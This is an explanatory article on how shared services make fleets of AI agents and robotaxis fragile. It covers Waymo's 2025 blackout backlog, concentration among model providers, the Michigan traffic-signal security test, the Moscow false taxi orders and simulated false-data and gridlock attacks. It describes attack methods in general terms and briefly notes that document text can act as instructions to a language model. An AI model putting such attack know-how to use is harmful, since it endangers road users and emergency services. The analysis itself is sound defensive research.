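# Systemic fragility when many AI agents depend on shared coordination infrastructure

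## What shared infrastructure do AI agents depend on?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions with little human direction. Examples include driverless cars and software assistants that browse the web, write code or process invoices. Nearly all agents depend on coordination infrastructure, the shared services through which they get tasks, permissions, information or each other's state. Because many agents use the same services, a fault in one service can stop or mislead many agents that are themselves working properly. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its loss stops everything that depends on it. Research on systemic fragility tries to find these points and determine whether coordinating the agents differently would contain the damage.

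### The services behind a car and a software assistant

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, employs no remote drivers. A computer in each car steers, brakes and picks a way through traffic, but a trip also depends on systems outside the car. A fleet server matches the car with a passenger and sends it the destination. Waymo also limits where and when its cars may drive, and according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, it may change those limits for some or all of its cars at times, such as in certain weather. These instructions reach the car over a mobile network. The car also uses a map that Waymo keeps up to date, and it reads traffic signals that belong to the city and run on the local utility's electricity.

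Some agents also depend on a shared pool of human staff. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to remote staff, who reply with information or a suggested path that the car can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the pool at about 70 people on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. This ratio works because each request takes only seconds and the cars do not normally send them all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, many cars sent requests at the same time, and Waymo acknowledged a backlog in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

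Driverless-vehicle companies plan for the loss of these links. Each vehicle has a fallback mode, which is what an agent or device does when it loses its normal coordination. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey in a letter that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro, two other developers, described much the same response to a lost connection, and Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs, and they include no test results. If they are accurate, a car that loses its link stops safely. But a fallback mode that suits a single vehicle may suit a fleet badly, because a few hundred cars that stop within the same ten minutes can block a district.

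A software agent depends even more on outside services. In an assistant that handles a firm's invoices, for example, a language model chooses each step, and that model usually runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The rest of the assistant's program runs in a cloud region, a group of nearby data centres where a company such as Amazon rents out computing capacity. A login service confirms whom the assistant is acting for and issues the credentials it needs to access the mailbox and the accounting system. Tool servers read and write data in those systems. If several agents share the job, a program called an orchestrator assigns work to them and collects the results.

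| What the agent needs | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moment-to-moment decisions | Computer on board | Model provider |
| Tasks | Fleet server | Orchestrator, or the user directly |
| Connection and computing | Mobile network | Cloud region |
| Information about its surroundings | Maps, traffic signals | Tool servers |
| Permission to act | Operating limits from the company | Login service |
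| Help with hard cases | Remote staff | A person who approves risky steps |

The largest difference is in the top row. A taxi that loses every outside service can still detect the road and park. An invoice assistant that loses its model provider cannot choose a next step, so unless its builders have arranged a substitute model, it halts, perhaps with half the invoices paid.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It describes a chain of dependencies from the model provider to an orchestration platform, then to the developer who builds an agent on that platform, and finally to the business that uses the agent. A company near the end of the chain may know little about what happens at the start. Of the 30 products, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common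 standard for connecting agents to tools. Sharing a protocol links agents less closely than sharing a server. If two agents use the same protocol to reach different tool servers, the failure of one server will not disable both agents, but a flaw in the protocol could affect both.

### Centralized, distributed and mixed coordination

Under centralized coordination, one service makes or relays the decisions that many agents follow. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research pipeline in which an orchestrator assigns literature search, summarising, code prototyping and validation to specialised agents, then merges their results. The specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all the later work suffers.

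Under distributed coordination, agents agree on actions among themselves or follow local rules, and no single service decides for them. A company might have separate agents for human resources, finance and IT support. When a new employee arrives, the three exchange messages to set up payroll and computer access, but each runs its own department and none directs the others.

Traffic signals can combine central adjustment with local operation. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes a Michigan road agency's network of just under a hundred signals. A controller in a roadside cabinet ran each intersection using its own sensors and stored timing plans, without input from neighbouring controllers. The controllers reported traffic conditions to a central server, which could send new timings to any of them. Each cabinet also held a separate hardware unit with the permitted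 combinations of lights wired into a circuit board. This unit took no instructions from the server or the controller. If the controller called for conflicting greens, the unit overrode it and put the intersection into a safe state such as blinking red.

Centralized and decentralized systems also differ in how their agents connect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a centralized system as one in which every agent exchanges messages only with an orchestrator, and a decentralized system as one in which every agent can message every other. With $n$ agents, the centralized design has $n$ links and the decentralized one has $n(n-1)/2$, so 1,000 agents need 1,000 links in the first and 499,500 in the second. Few real systems would connect every pair, but the difference explains why designers like a central orchestrator.

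A hub is a bottleneck, but it can also check agents' work. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of language models, tasks and architectures, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. Errors grew an estimated 17.2-fold when agents worked in isolation and a program joined their outputs, and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. Those estimates come from an analysis of execution logs. Measured by task completion, the practical effect was far smaller, with multi-agent teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The comparison is also between central checking and no coordination, so it provides little evidence about agents that check each other.

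### Control and dependency

AI agents that make decisions independently can still depend on the same infrastructure. OpenClaw is an open-source tool for running personal AI agents, often around the clock. No central service directs these agents, and their owners mostly have no connection to one another. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Anthropic stopped its flat-rate subscriptions from powering outside tools of this kind in April 2026, and users spent the weekend scrambling for alternatives. This change to a billing rule affected every OpenClaw agent that ran on such a subscription, even though Anthropic had given the agents no instructions.

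It was a mild case because Anthropic's models stayed available to anyone willing to pay by usage, and some users looked into models that run on their own machines. The following month, the company let subscribers use outside tools again under a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). If the same provider had had a technical failure, users would not have had a weekend to make other arrangements, and paying more would not have helped.

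Almost all of the 30 agent products that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. They warn that this shared dependency creates potential single points of failure through price changes, outages and declines in safety. Nine of the products let the customer choose among providers, but this helps only if someone has a second provider ready when the first one fails. The agents of HubSpot, a marketing-software company, support only OpenAI's models.

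Three model families for almost 30 products is a strong sign of concentration, but the index does not show how many agents a particular outage would stop. It counts products, whose user numbers can differ enormously. Agents on the same model family also may not share a server, since a provider can offer the same model from several regions and through several clouds.

A centrally controlled system can also have dispersed dependencies. For example, an orchestrator could direct ten agents that use models from four different companies, so that the agents all share only the orchestrator's server. Replacing the orchestrator with negotiation among the agents would remove that shared dependency. But if all ten agents then switched to the same model to make negotiation easier, they would all depend on a single company, even though the design would look distributed.

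### Terms for comparing designs

A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider could influence it. The invoice assistant's attack surface includes the login service and the tool servers. It also includes every document the assistant reads, because text in a document can act on a language model as an instruction. Adding agents and links generally enlarges the attack surface. Its size alone is a poor guide to the potential harm, which depends on reach, the number of agents that one compromised or failed point affects. In the Michigan network, a broken controller reached only one intersection, while the central server reached all of them.

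Failure correlation is the degree to which agents tend to fail at the same time. It often arises from a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail, as when outages stopped many robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan. Agents can also make the same mistake while every service is running. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models may share weaknesses and fail on the same input, so agreement among five agents may be no better evidence than one agent's answer. Their warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" applies even when one organisation controls every agent, which is the setting they studied.

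Recoverability is how quickly and fully a system returns to service, and how much manual work that takes. Measures that protect a system can make it harder to recover. After the hardware unit in a Michigan traffic-signal cabinet has forced its lights into the safe state, they stay there until a person resets the unit. That tradeoff is sensible for one intersection, but resetting units across a whole city would take technicians a long time.

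### A thousand agents with the same average

Failure correlation is easy to overlook because it doesn't change average downtime. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year.

Suppose first that the agents fail independently. On average, about one agent is down at any given moment, though often none is and occasionally three or four are. The chance that 100 or more are down at once is below one in $10^{160}$, so the company needs only a few spares.

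If one shared service instead causes every failure, each agent is still unavailable 0.1% of the time and the average number down is still one. But all 1,000 agents are down together for about 8.8 hours a year, and all of them work the rest of the time.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents down | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the year with no agent down | about 37% | 99.9% |
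| Chance that at least 100 are down at a given moment | below 1 in $10^{160}$ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hours a year with all 1,000 down | effectively none | about 8.8 |

The second row helps explain why people tolerate shared services. On almost every day of the year, the dependent fleet looks healthier than the independent one, and both have the same average availability of 99.9%.

A short formula locates the difference. Write $p$ for the share of time each agent is down and $\rho$ for the correlation between the failures of any two agents, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The average number down is $np$, and its variance, a measure of how widely the number swings around that average, is

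$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The correlation $\rho$ does not affect the average, but the variance includes it multiplied by $n-1$, so its effect grows with the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, the standard deviation rises from about 1 agent when $\rho$ is 0 to about 32 when $\rho$ is 1.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between, and formal models of joint failure can estimate where. Even a little shared downtime matters. If the common service causes only 1% of each agent's downtime, all 1,000 agents are still down together for about five minutes a year. Independent failures would never take them all down at once in the lifetime of the universe.

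The 8.8 hours could come as a single outage that lasts a full working day, or as roughly a hundred five-minute interruptions, which many users would hardly notice. The total excludes any time agents need to resume work after the service returns. That could be long for a fleet of taxis that has pulled over across a city, with passengers inside and limited staff to help.

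## What have documented attacks on traffic systems shown?

Evidence about attacks on traffic systems comes from real incidents, authorized field tests and simulations. Real incidents show what happened to drivers, but operators seldom publish a full explanation. In field tests, researchers attack working equipment with its owner's permission and can describe exactly what they found, although they have to avoid endangering the public. Simulations can cover a whole city, but their results depend on the modellers' assumptions. The best-documented real incidents involved human drivers, so they provide evidence about shared services but little about how driverless cars would respond.

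### An authorized test in Michigan

In 2014, Ghena and colleagues published what they described as the first public security evaluation of a working traffic-signal system. They tested a Michigan system of just under a hundred signals with the road agency's cooperation. Each controller made its own decisions, but all of them shared a wireless network that linked them to the agency's server. An intruder who got into that network at any one point could send commands to every intersection.

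The researchers changed the lights on command at one real intersection but did not take over the whole network. They inferred how far their control could extend from the way the agency had connected the network, and from a trial in which they reached one intersection's controller through another.

The hardware safety unit in each cabinet limited the danger. It blocked conflicting greens and enforced a minimum length for yellow and red lights. Any command that broke these rules triggered the intersection's safe state, which at the test site was a blinking yellow on the main road and a blinking red on the side road. But an intruder could still misuse permitted lights by holding every approach at red or cutting the greens short. To avoid notice, they could shift the timing of each intersection relative to its neighbours, which would look to drivers like a badly managed road network.

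Technicians had to reset each unit by hand, so an intruder who triggered the safe state remotely could disable signals faster than the agency could restore them. If five crews each needed half an hour per cabinet, including travel, they would take ten hours to reset 100 intersections, and an intruder who still had access could trigger the safe state again at intersections they had already reset. Ghena and colleagues concluded that the agency's remaining option would be to disconnect the intersections from one another. This is tolerable because each controller can run its intersection alone. Disconnection would stop new commands, but any settings the intruder had already changed would stay in place until staff removed them.

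Two of the study's design lessons apply well beyond traffic signals. First, each device should check for itself that a command is genuine, because a device that trusts everything on its network is only as secure as the network's weakest point. Second, safety hardware must be out of reach of any software an attacker might control. In a different system the team had studied, software could switch off the electronic safety controls. An ordinary fault would be unlikely to do that, but an attacker could deliberately.

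The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency that oversees road programmes, warned in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) that the flaws left safety dependent on the cabinet's safety unit. It recommended immediate fixes, which it expected to require staff time but little or no new equipment.

The study covered one agency's network more than a decade ago, and it is hard to tell how many cities have similar weaknesses now. Ghena and colleagues expected the problem to be widespread. When they reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security". There is little public evidence from other cities, partly because the systems' owners have reason to keep such findings private. Austin, Texas, evaluated the security of its signals in 2011 and did not release the results.

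### False taxi orders in Moscow

On 1 September 2022, false orders sent dozens of Yandex Taxi drivers to the same part of western Moscow and caused a traffic jam. The company, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, confirmed the attack. Holroyd reports in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* that it promised to settle compensation for drivers who had been stuck for at least 40 minutes.

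The attackers did not need to control any vehicle, because each driver received an order through the usual app and followed it. Any one of those orders would have been harmless, but sending so many drivers to one place at the same time caused the damage. A check on individual orders could therefore miss such an attack. A central dispatcher could find it by comparing all the orders, whereas a driver sees only one. Yandex said afterwards that it had improved its algorithm for detecting and preventing attacks of this kind.

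Accounts of the attack's length differ:

| Source of the estimate | Reported duration |
|---|---|
| Yandex Taxi, on the attack | Less than an hour |
| Forbes, on the traffic jam | More than two hours |
| Anonymous, on the traffic jam | Three hours |

Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers, claimed responsibility. Behr's *How Hackers Caused a Traffic Jam in Moscow* reports both Anonymous's and Yandex's figures for how long the jam lasted. The figures may differ partly because a jam can outlast the orders that caused it, but Yandex also had an interest in a low number and Anonymous in a high one. The jam itself is well established, but its cause is less certain because the two accounts differ. Anonymous said it had breached the app, whereas Yandex's statement mentioned only bulk orders, although Newsweek reported that the company had fixed a technical vulnerability.

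### Blank signs in Kansas City

Missouri and Kansas jointly run Kansas City Scout, a traffic information service that operates cameras and electronic message boards along the area's highways. Greig reported in *Kansas City system providing roadside weather, traffic info taken down by cyberattack* that staff shut down every system as a protective measure after a cyberattack on 25 April 2024. The boards went blank just before a weekend of severe storms, in which tornadoes killed four people in the region. Greig did not link the deaths to the outage. A highway patrol officer said her main concern was that the authorities could not use the boards to warn drivers about the weather.

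The roads stayed open, and emergency response crews kept running their routes. The two states published closures and crash reports on their own websites, apps and phone lines. These substitutes reached only people who thought to check them, whereas a roadside board reaches everyone who drives past.

Missouri's transport department, MoDOT, announced that the boards had resumed showing live information on 20 June, eight weeks after the attack. The website and its live camera views returned on 9 July, after 75 days, and staff were still working on the mobile app and other camera feeds. The same boards had frozen or gone blank in an earlier server failure that involved no attack, and MoDOT's *KC Scout Server Issues Result in Frozen or Blank Boards* estimated that repairs would take up to 48 hours. The department did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that after an attack staff must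 make sure no intruder remains before they reconnect anything, a step that an ordinary fault does not require.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Few confirmed attacks on road systems in 2025 and 2026 are public. The clearest ones disrupted services that cars or emergency crews depend on, rather than traffic signals.

On 26 January 2026, a cyberattack took down servers at Delta, a Russian company that provides alarms for homes, businesses and vehicles. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) relayed local reports that owners could not unlock their cars or silence their alarms. Some reportedly could not start their engines, and a few said their engines had failed on the road. Delta confirmed the attack and blamed an unnamed foreign state. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* quoted Delta's marketing director as saying "our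 architecture was unable to withstand a well-coordinated attack".

No one could have identified an attack from the symptoms alone. Porsche owners in Russia had similar trouble from 28 November 2025, when their cars failed to start or stalled soon after starting. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) reports that dealers attributed the trouble to blocked satellite alarms, which is not enough to count the case as an attack.

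An American case in March 2026 shows how a system's design can limit how many vehicles a central failure stops. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, supplies breath-testing devices that courts require in the cars of some people with drink-driving offences. The car starts only after the driver passes a test, and each device needs regular calibration. After an attack on 14 March, the company paused some of its systems as a precaution and could not complete calibrations. Service returned on 22 March, according to Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage*.

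Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the number of people unable to drive in the thousands. Mugglehead's figure of roughly 150,000 is almost certainly too high. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) gave that as the number of drivers the company serves, and CT Mirror (2026) explained that the outage stranded customers who were due for a calibration.

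If every device needs calibration once in $T$ days and the due dates are spread evenly, an outage of $D$ days strands about $D/T$ of the drivers. Some drivers in Connecticut must calibrate every 25 to 30 days, so an eight-day outage would strand about 27% to 32% of them. Almost none would be stranded in the first hour, and another 3% to 4% would be stranded each day. If the devices had needed the company's approval for every trip, the same outage would have stopped every car at once.

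Permission that lasts for weeks therefore gives an operator time to repair a shared service before most users notice, but it also takes longer to withdraw from someone who should no longer have it. Designers of software agents face the same tradeoff when they decide how long a login credential should last.

In the third case, malicious software infected the network of Suisun City, California, on 7 August 2026, and the city shut down the entire network to contain it. SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026) reported that the incident disrupted emergency call routing and the dispatch of police and fire crews. Crews could still respond because the county's dispatch centre took over. The public could keep calling the same emergency number, unlike in Kansas City, where people had to use substitute websites.

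In Kansas City, at Intoxalock and in Suisun City, operators switched off shared systems to contain an attack. The disruption from an attack therefore depends partly on how finely an operator can divide its network. An operator may be able to keep most systems running if it can isolate one infected server, but may have to shut down everything if its systems all trust each other.

### False data in simulated signals

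The Michigan researchers gave orders directly to a signal controller. An attacker could instead feed the controller false information about traffic. Several groups have simulated this kind of attack on different types of signal. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) uses a control system that sets green times from the position and speed messages that cars broadcast. *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) tests signals run by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) examines signals that follow a fixed timetable.

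| | Signals using vehicle messages | Signals using reinforcement learning | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | One four-way intersection | Four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota | Two intersections in a worked example |
| Traffic | Steady demand for five hours | Real peak and off-peak patterns for 45 minutes | Hypothetical flows |
| Assumed attack | False vehicles at every timing decision | False vehicle counts at all four intersections | False counts used to calculate the timetable |
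| Effect | Total delay up 19% or 23% | More stopped vehicles as the false counts grew | Total service time down by up to 35% |

In the study by Huang and colleagues, a single false vehicle at each decision increased delay by 19%, and up to ten increased it by 23%. If drivers normally lost 40 seconds at the intersection, a 19% increase would add about eight seconds. The false messages could change only the length and order of the green lights, within set limits, because the safety unit in the signal cabinet still prevented conflicting greens.

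The attacker in that simulation had a vehicle with valid credentials. A security check could confirm which vehicle had sent a message, but not whether the message was true. Huang and colleagues suggested comparing each reported movement with how real vehicles move, so that a traffic signal could discard implausible reports. They left testing this defence to later work.

Huang and colleagues considered false data a more realistic threat than direct control of signals, reasoning that agencies usually protect their equipment with firewalls and that an intruder would need conspicuous physical access. In the Michigan test, however, researchers took control without opening a cabinet. Agencies probably vary widely in how well they protect their networks, and neither study measured how common good protection is.

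Stern and Kiani found that when the data was accurate, reinforcement learning controllers left fewer vehicles stopped than a fixed timetable did. As the false counts grew, that advantage disappeared, and in off-peak traffic the learned controllers did worse than the timetable. At peak hours, demand was so high that queues were unstable under every controller, even without an attack. The paper graphs the results, averaged over ten runs at each level of attack, but gives no single percentage for the damage.

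The four learned controllers made decisions independently but had the same design and relied on the same kind of data, so they all had the same weakness. The simulation does not show whether trouble at one intersection would spread to the others, because the researchers attacked all four at once.

The fixed timetable was unaffected because it did not use live data. Such signals can still be attacked, although Stern called them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an account from the research centre that funded the project. Engineers calculate a timetable from traffic counts, and Ghafouri and colleagues showed that false counts can produce a bad one. Their 35% figure is a worst case that assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the network and the timing method. The Michigan team also found that an intruder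 could change stored timings directly. A fixed timetable does protect against false live data, and because it changes only when someone recalculates it, engineers have a chance to notice that the new version looks wrong.

Stern proposed a defence in which neighbouring intersections compare their vehicle counts. If one intersection counts 30 cars leaving towards the next, and the next counts 60 arriving from it, at least one count is probably wrong. The simulation did not include this defence. It would require links between the intersections, and each link could also carry false data.

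These percentages are a poor guide to the effect on an actual city. The Minnesota controllers had only ten training runs of 200 steps each, so better-trained ones might cope differently. The false counts they received were random, and a deliberate attacker might do more harm. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the attack continued for five hours without anyone noticing. Few real signals were open to this kind of attack when the earliest study appeared, because most followed fixed timetables (90% of US signals, by an estimate that Ghafouri and colleagues cited). Real signals were not yet using reinforcement learning at the time of CCAT's account, though Stern expected that they would. The more general finding, that a controller that gains its advantage from live data will lose it if the data is false, is easier to accept because it follows from the design.

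### Simulated gridlock in Manhattan

No one has recorded an attack that stopped a large share of a city's cars at once. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of such an attack in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. They assumed that the disabled cars would stop wherever they were, and asked when those cars would block every way through.

A single stopped car closes a one-lane street. A two-lane road closes only if disabled cars in the two lanes stand so close together that no other car can weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set that distance at 14 metres. For a road of length $L$ with $\ell$ lanes and $d$ disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, they estimated the probability of a complete blockage as

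$$P = 1-\left[1-\left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(Ld)^{\ell}},$$

where $s$ is the 14-metre distance. The product of the two terms in round brackets is the chance that one particular set of cars, one from each lane, blocks the road. The exponent counts how many such sets there are.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, a pair of disabled cars, one in each lane, has a 2.8% chance of blocking the way. With three disabled cars in each lane there are nine such pairs, and the chance of a blockage is 22%. With six in each lane there are 36 pairs, and the chance rises to 64%. Doubling the number of disabled cars therefore makes a blockage almost three times as likely. The formula closely matched the group's traffic simulations and also matched tests on recorded positions of real vehicles.

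Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to each street on a map of Manhattan, marked streets as open or blocked according to their probabilities, and measured how much of the network remained connected. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. That density is about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or about 30% of the cars in moderate traffic.

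Each of the four largest carmakers had about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the simulation, disabling one maker's cars at rush hour therefore had a more than 40% chance of breaking up the road network, and disabling two makers' cars had a more than 95% chance. If the city's connected cars instead used 20 separate communication networks, each with 5% of the cars, an attack on one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the road network. Dividing the cars this way would reduce the reach of each attack, though it would not make any single communication network harder to attack. The risk of gridlock would fall faster than the number of disabled cars.

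The 40% figure is very sensitive to its assumptions because one carmaker's share of a full city is almost exactly the density at which the network breaks up. The calculation treats every car from the affected maker as connected and vulnerable. If only half were, the density would fall to about 5% of capacity, the same as for one of the 20 separate networks. The model also covers only the immediate aftermath, before tow trucks or police could clear a lane. But the formula leaves out the ordinary congestion that builds up behind stopped cars, so it understates the disruption from smaller attacks.

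It is also uncertain whether an attack would make cars stop at all. A related paper, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), noted that a lack of data made it hard to say how an attack would affect a vehicle. Demonstrations and earlier studies suggested that cars might collide, enter a safe mode or shut down. Vivek and colleagues acknowledged that they had no large attack to test their predictions against. Traffic records were little help because New York had at most about 30 simultaneous accidents.

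Current robotaxi fleets are small by this model's standards. In the simulations, more than 95% of Manhattan's street network stayed open with up to about 2,500 disabled cars spread across it, and Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 is spread over several cities. But in one simulation, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in a single neighbourhood, so a fleet far too small to paralyse a city could still close part of it. Accidental outages have since stopped many robotaxis at once.

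## What happened when robotaxi fleets lost a service they shared?

Three such incidents occurred between December 2025 and July 2026. In each, many robotaxis stood still in traffic at the same time. No official has blamed an attack for any of them. The cars had something different in common each time, so no single repair would have prevented all three.

| | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | San Francisco, 4 July 2026 |
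|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Waymo | Baidu's Apollo Go | Waymo |
| Trigger | Substation fire that darkened traffic signals | "System failure", not explained further | Holiday crowds and road closures |
| What the cars had in common | Remote staff who confirmed crossings | Probably a link to Baidu's servers | The same traffic jam |
| Published scale | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | At least 100 cars | Dozens of cars |
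| Company's explanation | Filing with a timeline and counts | None by September 2026 | Short statements |

### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes also requests confirmation from remote staff that it can safely cross, and it waits at the intersection until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

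Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

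Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The car then drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

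The 1,593 stops averaged just under two per car in the area. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly reported them as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's entire San Francisco fleet at only about 1,000.

The count is hard to interpret even when read correctly. Waymo pointed out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute wait. But the company has not published how long the stops lasted, so readers can't distinguish a three-minute pause from an hour spent across a traffic lane. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had initially refused to release even the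 total, calling it a trade secret.

### The city's complaints

San Francisco's transport agency told the regulator in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that it had identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that same day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car.

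In the most serious documented delay, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. Stalled cars also held up public transport in seven incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The trouble had started well before the surge that Waymo described. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car out of their way.

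Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge of requests that had delayed its answers to the cars. The city therefore had trouble reporting blocked streets just as the cars were blocking them. SFMTA noted that dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

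Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car in the path of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later. Lurie said the company had complied with his request to clear the streets, but in its filing Waymo attributed the decision to road conditions.

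After Waymo suspended the service, hundreds of cars still had to park or reach a depot through the same dark intersections. Waymo brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Mission Local (2025) described groups of up to five stalled cars blinking their lights.

Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA said that it could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records, and that it had probably undercounted incidents because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The individual delays are well documented, but the total effect on emergency services is unknown.

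### How a short surge becomes a long delay

Early on, experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the blackout had disrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from remote staff. According to Waymo's later account, the cars' requests got through, but staff could not answer them quickly enough. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

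Such a backlog can outlast the surge that caused it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute and a blackout causes 100 a minute to arrive for 30 minutes. The queue grows by 60 a minute, reaching 1,800 requests. Arrivals then fall to 10 a minute, so the queue shrinks by 30 a minute and takes another hour to clear. If staff answer in order of arrival, a car that sends its request at the end of the surge waits 45 minutes.

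In general, if requests arrive at a rate $a$ for a time $T$, staff can answer at a rate $c$, and arrivals then fall to $b$, the backlog and the time needed to clear it are

$$B=(a-c)\,T \qquad\text{and}\qquad t=\frac{B}{c-b}.$$

Small changes in these rates can have large effects, as the same invented example shows:

| Change to the example | Requests waiting when the surge ends | Time to clear them | Longest wait |
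|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Cars send half as many requests during the surge | 300 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Staff can answer twice as many | 600 | about 9 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| The surge lasts 10 minutes | 600 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Halving the requests cuts the backlog by five-sixths, because only the requests beyond what staff can answer accumulate. A system like this gives little warning for the same reason. Staff in the example keep up with 39 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. Waymo's fleet similarly went from no notable trouble to a citywide problem within an hour, although the signals had been failing since noon.

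These numbers are much larger than San Francisco's. A real backlog can hardly exceed the number of cars in the fleet, because a car waiting for an answer has little need to send a second request.

Waymo's changes after the blackout address each quantity in the example. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces how many confirmations they request. An internal alert tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it could not say by how many people.

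Of these changes, reducing the number of requests is probably the most useful, since extra staff take time to start work and an alert helps only after trouble has begun. But Waymo added the confirmations to catch mistakes at intersections, and it is now removing some of them for blackouts, when intersections are most disorderly. Conditions can vary within a single trip. In Fortune, a passenger described how his car kept moving through quiet streets after the power failed, then stopped at a busy intersection a minute from his destination. Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals confidently in the vast majority of cases, but it has not published how often staff corrected a car that asked for confirmation, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety the checks provided.

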